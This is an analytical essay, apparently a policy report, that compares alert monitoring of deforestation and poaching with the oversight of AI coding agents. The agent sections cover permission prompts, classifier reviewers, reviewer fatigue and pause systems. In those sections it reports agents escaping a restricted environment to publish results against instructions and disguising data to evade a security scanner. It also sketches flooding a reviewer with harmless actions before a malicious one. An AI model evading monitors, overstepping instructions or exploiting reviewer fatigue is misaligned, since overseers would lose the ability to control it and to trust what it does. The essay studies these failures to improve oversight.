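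The effect may have been weaker in the second year because the Peruvian state ran a campaign against coca growing that year. Clearing seems to have dropped in the control communities that had lost the most forest. If so, the gap between the groups would have narrowed even if the monitors worked as well as before. Slough and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive.

Researchers ran similar experiments in community monitoring of shared resources at five other sites. The average effect across all six sites was smaller than in Peru but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.005). These results are good evidence that monitoring a shared resource helps, but weaker evidence that satellite alerts in particular do.

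The trial also provides little evidence about overload, because its monitors covered far less land than Brazilian inspectors do. The average community held about 65 km², or 22 km² for each of its three monitors, while each Brazilian inspector is responsible for about 11,000 km². The monitors could also walk to most of their alerts, unlike an analyst in Brasília.

Most people who receive GLAD alerts get no training or pay. They subscribe to emails about an area through Global Forest Watch. In *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues randomly sampled forested one-kilometre squares in 22 tropical countries. They tested whether clearing changed when alerts became available, and whether it changed where someone had subscribed. The data run from 2011 to 2018, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The researchers excluded subscriptions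 by academics and by staff of the World Resources Institute, which runs the platform, and any subscription covering more than 100 million hectares, according to the University of Maryland.

Making alerts available had no significant effect on deforestation. Where people had subscribed to them, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% in Africa, relative to its 2011–2016 average, but did not detectably change in South America or Asia. The effect in Africa was larger in protected areas and concessions, where somebody has the legal authority to respond.

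Moffette and colleagues could not assign subscriptions at random, which is the study's main weakness. A park that wins a grant may hire rangers and sign up for alerts in the same month, and any reduction in forest loss due to the rangers would then look like an effect of the alerts. A subscription also doesn't show that anyone opened the emails. The results could differ between continents because Brazil and Peru had their own national alert systems, so another email may have added little, but a benefit on only one of three continents is still less convincing than a benefit on all three.

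### Alerts for an enforcement agency

Ibama sends agents where clearing is worst, so places with many fines also tend to have a lot of clearing. A plain comparison of municipalities therefore makes enforcement look useless. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) avoids this problem by using variation in cloud cover. DETER relied on optical images in the years studied, so it raised no alerts for ground under cloud, and agents were less likely to go there. If clouds affect the next year's clearing only by keeping agents away, any extra clearing after a cloudy year must come from reduced enforcement.

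The study followed 521 Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016. It compared cloudier and clearer years in the same municipality, after removing changes common to the whole region and adjusting for rainfall, temperature, farm prices and clouds in the PRODES images used to measure deforestation. It used deforestation fines to measure how often agents were present. A 10-percentage-point increase in cloud cover reduced fines by 5.6%.

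Each additional fine reduced the next year's clearing by about 5%. The average municipality had 10.5 fines a year, and Assunção and colleagues estimate that a 50% increase, or about five more fines, would reduce clearing by 25%. This estimate is imprecise, since the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 51%.

The method also depends on clouds having a strong enough effect on fines, and the usual test gives 10.1, barely above the customary minimum of ten. In addition, a municipality that has a cloudy year tends to have another the next year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of different years' enforcement. Picchetti (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments*, reanalysed the data using only the part of each year's cloud cover that the previous year's did not predict. The estimated effect of each fine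 fell from 5% to 3.6%, which implies that 50% more enforcement would reduce clearing by about 19%. The effect also faded within about two years.

Picchetti used two tests to check whether the result could be chance. One gave a p-value of 0.014. The other, more cautious test gave 0.35, but in Picchetti's simulations it almost never detected a real effect unless cloud cover was far more persistent than it is in the Amazon. A variant based on state averages was not significant under either test. On balance, enforcement guided by DETER probably did reduce clearing, but the size of the reduction is not well known.

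Much larger claims rest on a simulation in the same study, which predicts 279,000 km² of clearing from 2007 to 2016 if DETER had never existed and fines had stayed at their 2002–2004 level. Actual clearing was 69,500 km², which implies a saving of about 21,000 km² a year. Ferreira's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Public Economics* (2022), estimates that real-time alerts saved about 450 km² a year between 2011 and 2020, nearly fifty times less.

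The two estimates measure different things. The simulation removes all the extra enforcement of the DETER years, including any that came from new money or political will, and extrapolates linearly well beyond the small changes that clouds cause. Ferreira counts only the inspections that the alerts brought about, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what alerts add to a given staff. However, the thesis also gives a saving of 1,000 square kilometres over a decade, which does not fit with 450 a year.

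Ferreira's study is more useful because it follows an alert through each stage. DETER detected a growing share of clearing over the decade, with relatively few false positives. When a DETER alert arrived, the probability that Ibama fined someone there almost doubled, whereas satellite fire alerts barely changed it. Inspected places were then 10% less likely to show any clearing, even three years later. Overall, the alerts raised an offender's chance of inspection by about three percentage points a year.

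Where inspection was more likely, farmers who still cleared land used fire more often, perhaps to escape detection. Fire can spread well beyond the plot a farmer wants to clear, so some of the forest that enforcement saves from clearing may burn instead.

### Remote embargoes have no comparison group

Those estimates come mainly from years when agents travelled to the sites. Nobody appears to have published a comparable evaluation of Ibama's current collective remote embargoes, which Congress may restrict. The evidence in their favour consists of before-and-after counts, such as the 63% rise in Ibama's Amazon fines that the Brazilian government reports, but the change of government in 2023 could explain those changes.

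An embargo also has to change how people use the land. Farming or grazing continued on most of the land under deforestation embargoes from 2008 to 2017, and agents seldom went back to check. Satellites now make checking much cheaper, so the old record may be too pessimistic. Still, it shows why issuing embargoes faster from a desk might not protect proportionately more forest, particularly if landowners take a visit from armed agents more seriously than a notice in the gazette.

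Ibama's collective embargoes would suit a good study because they reach less than 0.5% of registered properties in Pará, which leaves many similar clearings with no embargo. Researchers could compare later clearing and regrowth on patches just above and just below whatever cut-off Ibama used to choose them. The study would be stronger if Ibama picked the first batch by lot when it had more eligible patches than it could process in a month.

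### Predicted risk and snares on the ground

The strongest field evidence in wildlife protection concerns PAWS, the software that ranks places for ranger patrols. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas that rangers had seldom visited, sorted them by predicted risk and did not tell the rangers the predictions. The next table combines the two trials at each park. Its last column uses the published distances to adjust for how far the rangers walked.

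| Park | Predicted risk | Squares where rangers found poaching | Such squares per 100 km walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | High | 23 of 54 | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls | Medium | 12 of 55 | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls | Low | 3 of 23 | 5.2 |
| Srepok | High | 21 of 64 | 12.0 |
| Srepok | Medium | 7 of 65 | 3.9 |
| Srepok | Low | None | 0 |

In Murchison Falls, rangers found poaching in 43% of the high-risk squares they visited and 13% of the low-risk ones. This result is weaker than it first appears, because they also walked much further in the high-risk squares, and a longer search finds more snares. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in no more high-risk squares than medium-risk ones. This adjustment overcorrects somewhat, because a square counts only once however many snares it holds, so walking further after the first find adds distance without adding to the count.

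The Srepok trials provide much better evidence. Rangers walked between 173 and 181 kilometres in each risk group and found poaching in a third of the high-risk squares and none of the low-risk ones. The results of both trials were statistically significant.

In the first month of the PAWS test at the sanctuary, rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. This comparison is unreliable because the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* itself criticises an earlier PAWS test in another park for comparing a month's finds with historical averages.

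These tests show that the software can distinguish areas of high and low poaching risk, at least in Srepok. They don't show that poaching fell, because they didn't compare areas where rangers followed PAWS's recommendations with areas that went without it. They also tested forecasts for the coming months, not alerts that a person is on a trail.

### Whether patrols keep poachers away

Removing snares saves the animals they would have caught, but rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares. If patrols do much good, they must therefore do most of it by deterring people from setting snares. Xu, Perrault and colleagues looked for this effect in *Game Theory on the Ground*, using patrol records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth National Parks in Uganda from 2010 to 2016. They gave each square kilometre its own baseline level of poaching, adjusted for how far rangers were walking at the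 time, and estimated the effect of earlier patrols.

More patrolling in one period was associated with less poaching in the next. When patrol effort in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding poaching in the following quarter were about 15% lower in Murchison Falls and 7% lower in Queen Elizabeth. From one year to the next, the reduction was about 26%. These figures are only rough, because the paper gives no confidence intervals and managers had not chosen patrol routes at random.

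Xu and colleagues also conclude that poachers moved to neighbouring squares. Their evidence is that poaching finds in nearby squares in one period predicted more finds in the square itself in the next. Displacement could explain this pattern, but so could poachers favouring certain parts of a park, which would make finds cluster there. A better test would be whether finds in a square increased after extra patrolling, rather than extra poaching, in neighbouring squares.

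Camera alerts may not reduce poaching if poachers just move along the fence instead of leaving the park. A park that guards six trails could then record fewer intrusions on all six and still lose as many animals as before.

### Arrests after camera alerts

Rangers in the Grumeti reserve in Tanzania and the Dudhwa tiger reserve in India have arrested poachers after alerts from TrailGuard, a trail camera that checks each picture for people before transmitting it. These arrests show that the whole process can work, with the camera detecting someone, a person judging the picture correctly and a patrol arriving in time. Without alerts, rangers rarely meet poachers. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, they did so 111 times in the seven years that Xu and colleagues studied, and 54 of those meetings led to arrests or fines.

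The number of arrests is a poor measure of poaching. Suppose poachers enter a park 200 times a year and rangers catch them 4% of the time, making eight arrests. Cameras then double the catch rate to 8%, poachers hear about them, and intrusions fall by half. Rangers still make eight arrests, so the cameras appear to have had no effect. If the cameras had made no difference and poaching had doubled, arrests would have risen to 16, and the park would probably have credited the cameras.

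No controlled study seems to have measured the effect of real-time camera or gunshot alerts on poaching. Parks could run one without much new equipment by switching the live alerts on and off in randomly chosen weeks, while the cameras kept recording, and comparing how often rangers intercepted someone. This would measure how much the alerts help rangers catch people. Measuring deterrence would take a longer study across several parks, with some starting the alerts later than others, because poachers wouldn't know which weeks the alerts were on. The outcome should be the number of carcasses or snares found by a separate team that searches each area with equal effort, so that the evaluation doesn't rely on data from the cameras being evaluated.

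Some managers would refuse, with good reason, to leave alerts off while rhinos are at risk. A park that can afford only half the cameras it wants has an easier choice, because it could pick at random which trails get cameras first.

### Alert, local knowledge, pay or sanction

Slough and colleagues tested chosen monitors, training, pay and alerts together, and they call for studies that separate the parts. No single trial has separated them, but there are some clues across the studies.

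Alerts on their own seem to do little. Moffette and colleagues found no effect from making alerts available, but they did find a benefit in places where somebody had asked for them.

Local knowledge probably contributes more than the software's designers first assumed. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked further in the high-risk squares without knowing the predictions, which suggests they already had a fair idea of where poachers went. When PAWS researchers rode with patrols in Srepok, they saw rangers change course for clues such as trampled grass and concluded that prescribing an exact path was unrealistic, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). In Peru, monitors' reports of deforestation doubled over the first year, although the monitors patrolled no further. They may have learned from the alerts or from the walking, but the trial can't separate the two.

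Pay has a clearer effect on who does the work. Residents of the programme communities were 22.5 percentage points more likely to name the monitors as the authority over the forest, but were less willing to contribute to community patrols. Slough and colleagues see this shift as useful, because volunteer patrols suffer when everyone leaves the job to others. But if the money stopped, a community could end up with neither paid monitors nor its old patrols.

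The case for sanctions is the strongest of the four, though it is partly indirect. Baggott (2024), in *Department of Economics study*, describes research on a Brazilian policy that reduced deforestation by 43% by combining satellite monitoring with prompt inspections and fines in selected places. The satellite monitoring system, DETER, covered the whole Amazon, so deforestation in the selected places probably fell because of the inspections and fines rather than better images.

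Fines are unlikely to be the main reason. If an alert raises the chance of inspection by three percentage points and the fine is 200,000 reais, the alert adds 6,000 reais to the expected cost of clearing. But offenders usually pay less than 5% of their fines, so the added cost is below 300 reais. Agents who arrive while the crew is still working can seize or burn a tractor, and the owner can't delay that loss by appealing. Assunção and colleagues think both the fear of punishment and the loss of machinery contributed, but their method can't separate the two effects.

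The presence of the state may matter in itself. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used the same cloud method and found that enforcement guided by DETER reduced homicides in the region by 15%. Fines for felling trees don't directly deter murder, so agents on the ground seem to change behaviour well beyond deforestation. An embargo imposed remotely would presumably lack that effect.

### What the results say about reviewers

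None of these studies measured how well reviewers judged the alerts. Ferreira comes closest by showing that Ibama acted on DETER's alerts, but an agency can still act on the wrong ones. A programme might reduce clearing despite poor review, because landowners respond to their chance of being caught and cannot see how carefully an analyst checked the image.

Careless review should still weaken the effect in the end. Let q₁ be the chance of a sanction for someone who clears illegally, q₀ the chance for someone who doesn't, and S the cost of the sanction. A landowner who thinks only about money will clear if the gain exceeds

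(q₁ − q₀) × S

With S at 200,000 reais, q₁ at 7% and q₀ at 1%, the deterrent is worth 12,000 reais. If careless reviewers sanction more innocent owners and q₀ rises to 4%, it falls to 6,000 reais, even though the agency punishes just as many guilty people and issues more orders. Missed clearings also weaken the deterrent by lowering q₁, and sanctioning at random would eliminate it because q₁ and q₀ would be equal.

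The size of that effect in practice is unknown, but Ibama could measure it. The agency could randomly assign municipalities to either a quick or a slower check of each alert, with the same total staff hours in each group. Reviewers doing quick checks would get through more alerts but make more mistakes. A year later, PRODES would show which group had less new clearing, and appeals would give some idea of how many owners Ibama had wrongly embargoed in each.

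## What carries over to the oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and repeats. Many companies use agents to write and run code, and one agent can issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Monitoring software flags commands that might delete data, leak secrets or go beyond what the user asked for, and someone has to decide what to do about each alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large software organisations where review capacity was scarce even before agents began to propose changes.

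| | Forest or park | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event to catch | Illegal clearing, a poacher on a trail | An action that the user did not authorise |
| Source of alerts | Satellite software, a camera's classifier | A model that checks the agent's commands, and sometimes its written reasoning |
| Reviewer | An analyst or control-room operator | The user, or the developer's staff |
| If nobody reads the alert | The clearing or the hunt continues | The agent waits, if the alert is a permission prompt. Otherwise the action stands |
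| Independent record of missed events | PRODES for Brazil's forests | Usually none |

A permission prompt stops the agent until the user answers, so an overloaded user loses time but doesn't miss anything. That delay is a strong reason to click "approve". An alert sent after the action, like an alert about a clearing, does no good until someone reads it.

Agents also cause irrelevant alerts. A command to delete a database is dangerous, but the user may have asked for exactly that.

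### What the laboratories report

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people approve carelessly, because most commands are harmless and approving them is usually right.

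In one experiment, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace the prompts with an automatic reviewer. The testers also risked little, since they were not working on their own projects. But even if people caught three times as many of these commands when working on their own code, they would still miss more than half.

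Many users avoid the prompts, much as Delphi's reviewers gave up on their alert list. About 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer, called auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers. A fast filter checks each command that could do real damage, and a slower step re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step reduced this to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second step raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both steps could be anywhere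 from about 9% to 30%.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would overwhelm a small staff. Suppose a company's agents issue a million commands a day, 100 of them dangerous. At those rates, the two steps would flag 83 dangerous commands and about 4,000 harmless ones, a precision of 2%, close to the park operator's 2.3%. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them would require 17 full-time reviewers, while using the fast filter alone would require more than 350.

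Auto mode avoids this load by sending most refusals back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Neither post gives the number of Anthropic staff who read what its safety systems flag. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how the company monitors an agent built to work for very long periods, doesn't give the number of OpenAI's reviewers either. An outsider cannot work out from these accounts how many alerts each reviewer gets, although it is possible to estimate how much land each Brazilian inspector covers.

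### A model in which more review does harm

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard program that gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer starts out perfect and then tires:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. If C is 25, that chance is 100% up to the 25th action, falls to 50% by the 50th, and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

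| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the guard escalates some actions to the reviewer but not all of them. If it escalates too few, it approves dangerous actions itself, and if it escalates too many, harmless actions tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive.

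This is a simulation, and Turan says that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The 125 test actions were also chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so the 64% is not a guide for a real office. At that level the reviewer still tires, because 64% of 125 actions is 80 reviews. The guard in the simulation is so weak that an exhausted reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is still better than no reviewer.

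The peak also depends on the order of review. Turan's reviewer takes actions as they come, so a harmless one can use up attention needed for a dangerous one later. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest, each extra escalation would go to the end of the list and couldn't affect the ones before it. Escalating everything would then be safest, though it would take the most time. Sorting by risk is possible when someone reviews alerts after the fact, but not when a user has to answer prompts live.

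The vendor's experiment offers some human evidence for the falling curve, since the testers' catch rate dropped from 17% to 5%. The drop may not be due to fatigue alone, because people who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. The experiment also suggests that Turan's curve starts much too high, since the testers' best rate was below the 20% that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. Fatigue may have lowered their catch rate by 12 percentage points, but they were missing 83% of the dangerous commands before it set in.

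An attacker could exploit the fatigue that Turan assumes by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. Suppose the reviewer's limit, C, is 25 and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one is her 45th review, 20 past her limit, and she misses it 40% of the time. If the guard escalates 26% of routine actions instead, she stays within her limit until the attacker has sent about 100. The calculation assumes that the malicious action scores high enough to reach her, which is less certain with a guard that escalates less.

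### Fewer decisions, chosen better

A reviewer's attention is worth budgeting regardless of Turan's curve, because a user who answers a hundred prompts about routine commands gains almost nothing from ninety of them. But if people catch only 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh, cutting the number of prompts can't by itself make them good reviewers.

Asking people to review different things, such as plans instead of single commands, may help more. Users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people read the plans.

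Approving a plan doesn't cover what an agent improvises later. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. No user would have found that step in the plan, so a company that has people review plans instead of individual commands still needs something else to check the commands.

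### Auditing whole sessions

Random audits of unflagged actions are easier for agents than for forests, because the company already has the logs and nobody has to drive to the site. But OpenAI found that its long-running model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable, and an auditor who sampled single commands would pass each of those steps. Auditors therefore have to sample whole sessions, which may each contain days of work, so the two-minute review no longer applies.

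The auditor also needs a standard for what counts as a serious event. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three personas of one model are a poor substitute for people, but people would probably disagree too. Whether a forest has been felled, by contrast, does not depend on the reviewer's opinion.

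### Stopping first and reviewing later

Pausing an AI agent usually delays its user by a few minutes, so a company can justify a pause on much weaker evidence than would be needed to justify an embargo on a farm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for models in research, internal use and public release. They include a way to halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the central system that halts the output.

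*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a training job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job at once. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses if it doesn't. Servers store recent permissions for a short time, which delays the stop, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse all requests.

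Stopping the activity before reviewing the alert suits a small staff, because the reviewer can take ten minutes over the case without letting the harm get worse. OpenAI uses the same approach for its long-running agent. A monitor follows the whole session and can pause it, and the user then reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

A pause can't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI had told that agent to post its results on a public benchmark only to the company's internal chat. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results on the benchmark's public page. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Stopping an agent also depends on working equipment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)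 reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in an incident that September. Companies therefore need to block irreversible actions in advance, such as publishing data or deleting the only copy.

### People to answer the alerts

Someone has to decide whether a paused job should restart. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. According to the article, the monitoring requires about a fifth more computing power.

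Under this rule, overload causes needless stops instead of missed events. If OpenAI's reviewers were as busy as the park operator with 205 alerts a day, about one false alarm in nine would halt a job because nobody answered in time. At 235 alerts a day, almost three in four would. Needless stops are much safer than missed events, but researchers whose work keeps stopping will press for a less sensitive monitor. The company would then need more reviewers or fewer false alarms to keep the threshold where it was.

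In a park, the number of patrols limits how many alerts staff can respond to. An agent can be stopped by refusing its request, so the limit is instead the time of people who can work out what the agent did and repair any damage. When no user is present, Claude Code ends the session after repeated refusals.

The reviewer's answer also has to have an effect, because a correct judgement that is only logged may not prevent anything. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from a gate, which changes what the agent can do next.

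### Testing the reviewers

The vendor's experiment was a seeded test like those airports use, and it revealed a weakness that approval rates could only suggest. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment measured the group's performance but couldn't identify which testers were good reviewers. To find out, a company would have to test the same people repeatedly and ensure that the test commands never run.

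Software can be given far more of these tests than a person can. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that auto mode missed. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested the classifier again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

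Synthetic attacks cover only part of the problem, because they are malicious by design, while real agents more often overstep when trying to help. In most of the real cases that auto mode missed, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

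That mistake resembles Ibama's permit problem, except that Ibama can search a permit database, while an agent's authorization is often one vague sentence from its user. Test cases should therefore include harmful actions that the user seems to have approved, as well as obvious attacks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A clearing stays visible for years, so INPE can count what DETER missed. An agent's mistake, such as copying a password to the wrong place or adding a subtle fault to code that still runs, may go unnoticed. Anthropic's 52 test cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. They exclude every mistake that nobody noticed, so the real miss rate could be well above 17%.

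Agents leave much better records than poachers, so a developer can test new safeguards on past incidents, while a park cannot rerun past intrusions to test better cameras. When OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

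Agents also act in seconds. One that issues a command every five seconds can issue seven more during a 35-second shutdown, on top of those it issued before the monitor reacted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. But software can make an agent wait, which a ranger cannot do to a poacher. Waiting is practical before a rare, irreversible step, but requiring it before every command would make the agent too slow to be useful.

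The monitor and the agent may miss the same problems, as two satellite systems can when they use the same images. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the classifier was also a Claude model, so it could plausibly misjudge a command in the same way as the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something, but this doesn't prevent both from making the same error.

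People don't necessarily catch what the software misses. The vendor's figures imply that testers caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, or 15%, but only six of the 116 that it allowed, or 5%. The commands that got past the software were probably harder for anyone to recognise. A company that multiplied the software's miss rate by the human one, as if the two were independent, would overestimate its protection.

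Being watched can change behaviour in both settings. The evidence that Brazilian landowners cut smaller patches to avoid detection is weak, but OpenAI saw its model evade a check on purpose. After a security scanner blocked an attempt, the model disguised what it was sending, and the stated aim in its written reasoning was to get past the scanner.

An agent might also behave well only when its surroundings suggest that someone is checking. In forest monitoring that would count as success, because a landowner who fears being seen by a satellite leaves the trees standing. It would be acceptable in an agent too, if monitoring covered all of its work. But in a test, the company would see too few serious events, underestimate the base rate and hire too few reviewers.

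### AI reviewers

Auto mode is good evidence that software can take over much of the reading. In an experiment by its vendor, Anthropic, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and only flagged sessions were included.

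Software can also investigate alerts in more depth, but this takes longer. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) had several AI agents share the work of investigating alerts about possible network attacks. One agent chose the type of investigation, others gathered evidence from company records, and another reached a verdict. The group's reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent using the same tools, but it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45.

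The improvement is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues calculate the rate from alerts the system labelled as needing no action, where a mistake would normally be a missed attack rather than a false alarm. They don't separately report the share of real attacks caught. Two and a half minutes is short enough for an alert that would otherwise wait hours for an analyst, but far too long to hold each of an agent's commands.

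Adding more AI reviewers can fail for the same reason as adding more people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

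With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that a team caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent caught. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

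Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and when they found a fault outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others. Many of the obvious remedies didn't reliably help. The researchers tried assigning each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review their work. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, the teams reliably matched a single agent only when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent had both the responsibility for meeting them and the authority to change anyone's work.

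These agents were building software, not reading alerts, and all of them were Claude models, so the result may not carry over in detail. Still, it fits the difference between auto mode and the failed reviewers. Auto mode's classifier answers one narrow question and can block the command. It is weaker against harm that builds up over many commands. In those cases, OpenAI's session monitor comes closer to what the successful safety lead did.

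A company that uses AI reviewers still needs people to set the rules and audit the results. A small staff could do this properly even for a very large number of commands. But if a model from the same family as the reviewers does the audit, a shared blind spot could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Under Article 26, organisations that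 use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties depend on what a system does, and being an agent doesn't make it high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while one that edits a company's website would not. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028.

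Article 14 sets no maximum number of alerts per reviewer and no minimum time for a decision. It specifies how many people must check a result only for systems that identify individuals remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For those systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Requiring separate checks makes it harder for each person to leave the job to the other.

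The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance, which isn't binding law, says oversight must tangibly improve outcomes. That condition is harder to meet than letting the user monitor, evaluate and intervene. A permission prompt allows all three but may improve outcomes very little. If the vendor's testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.
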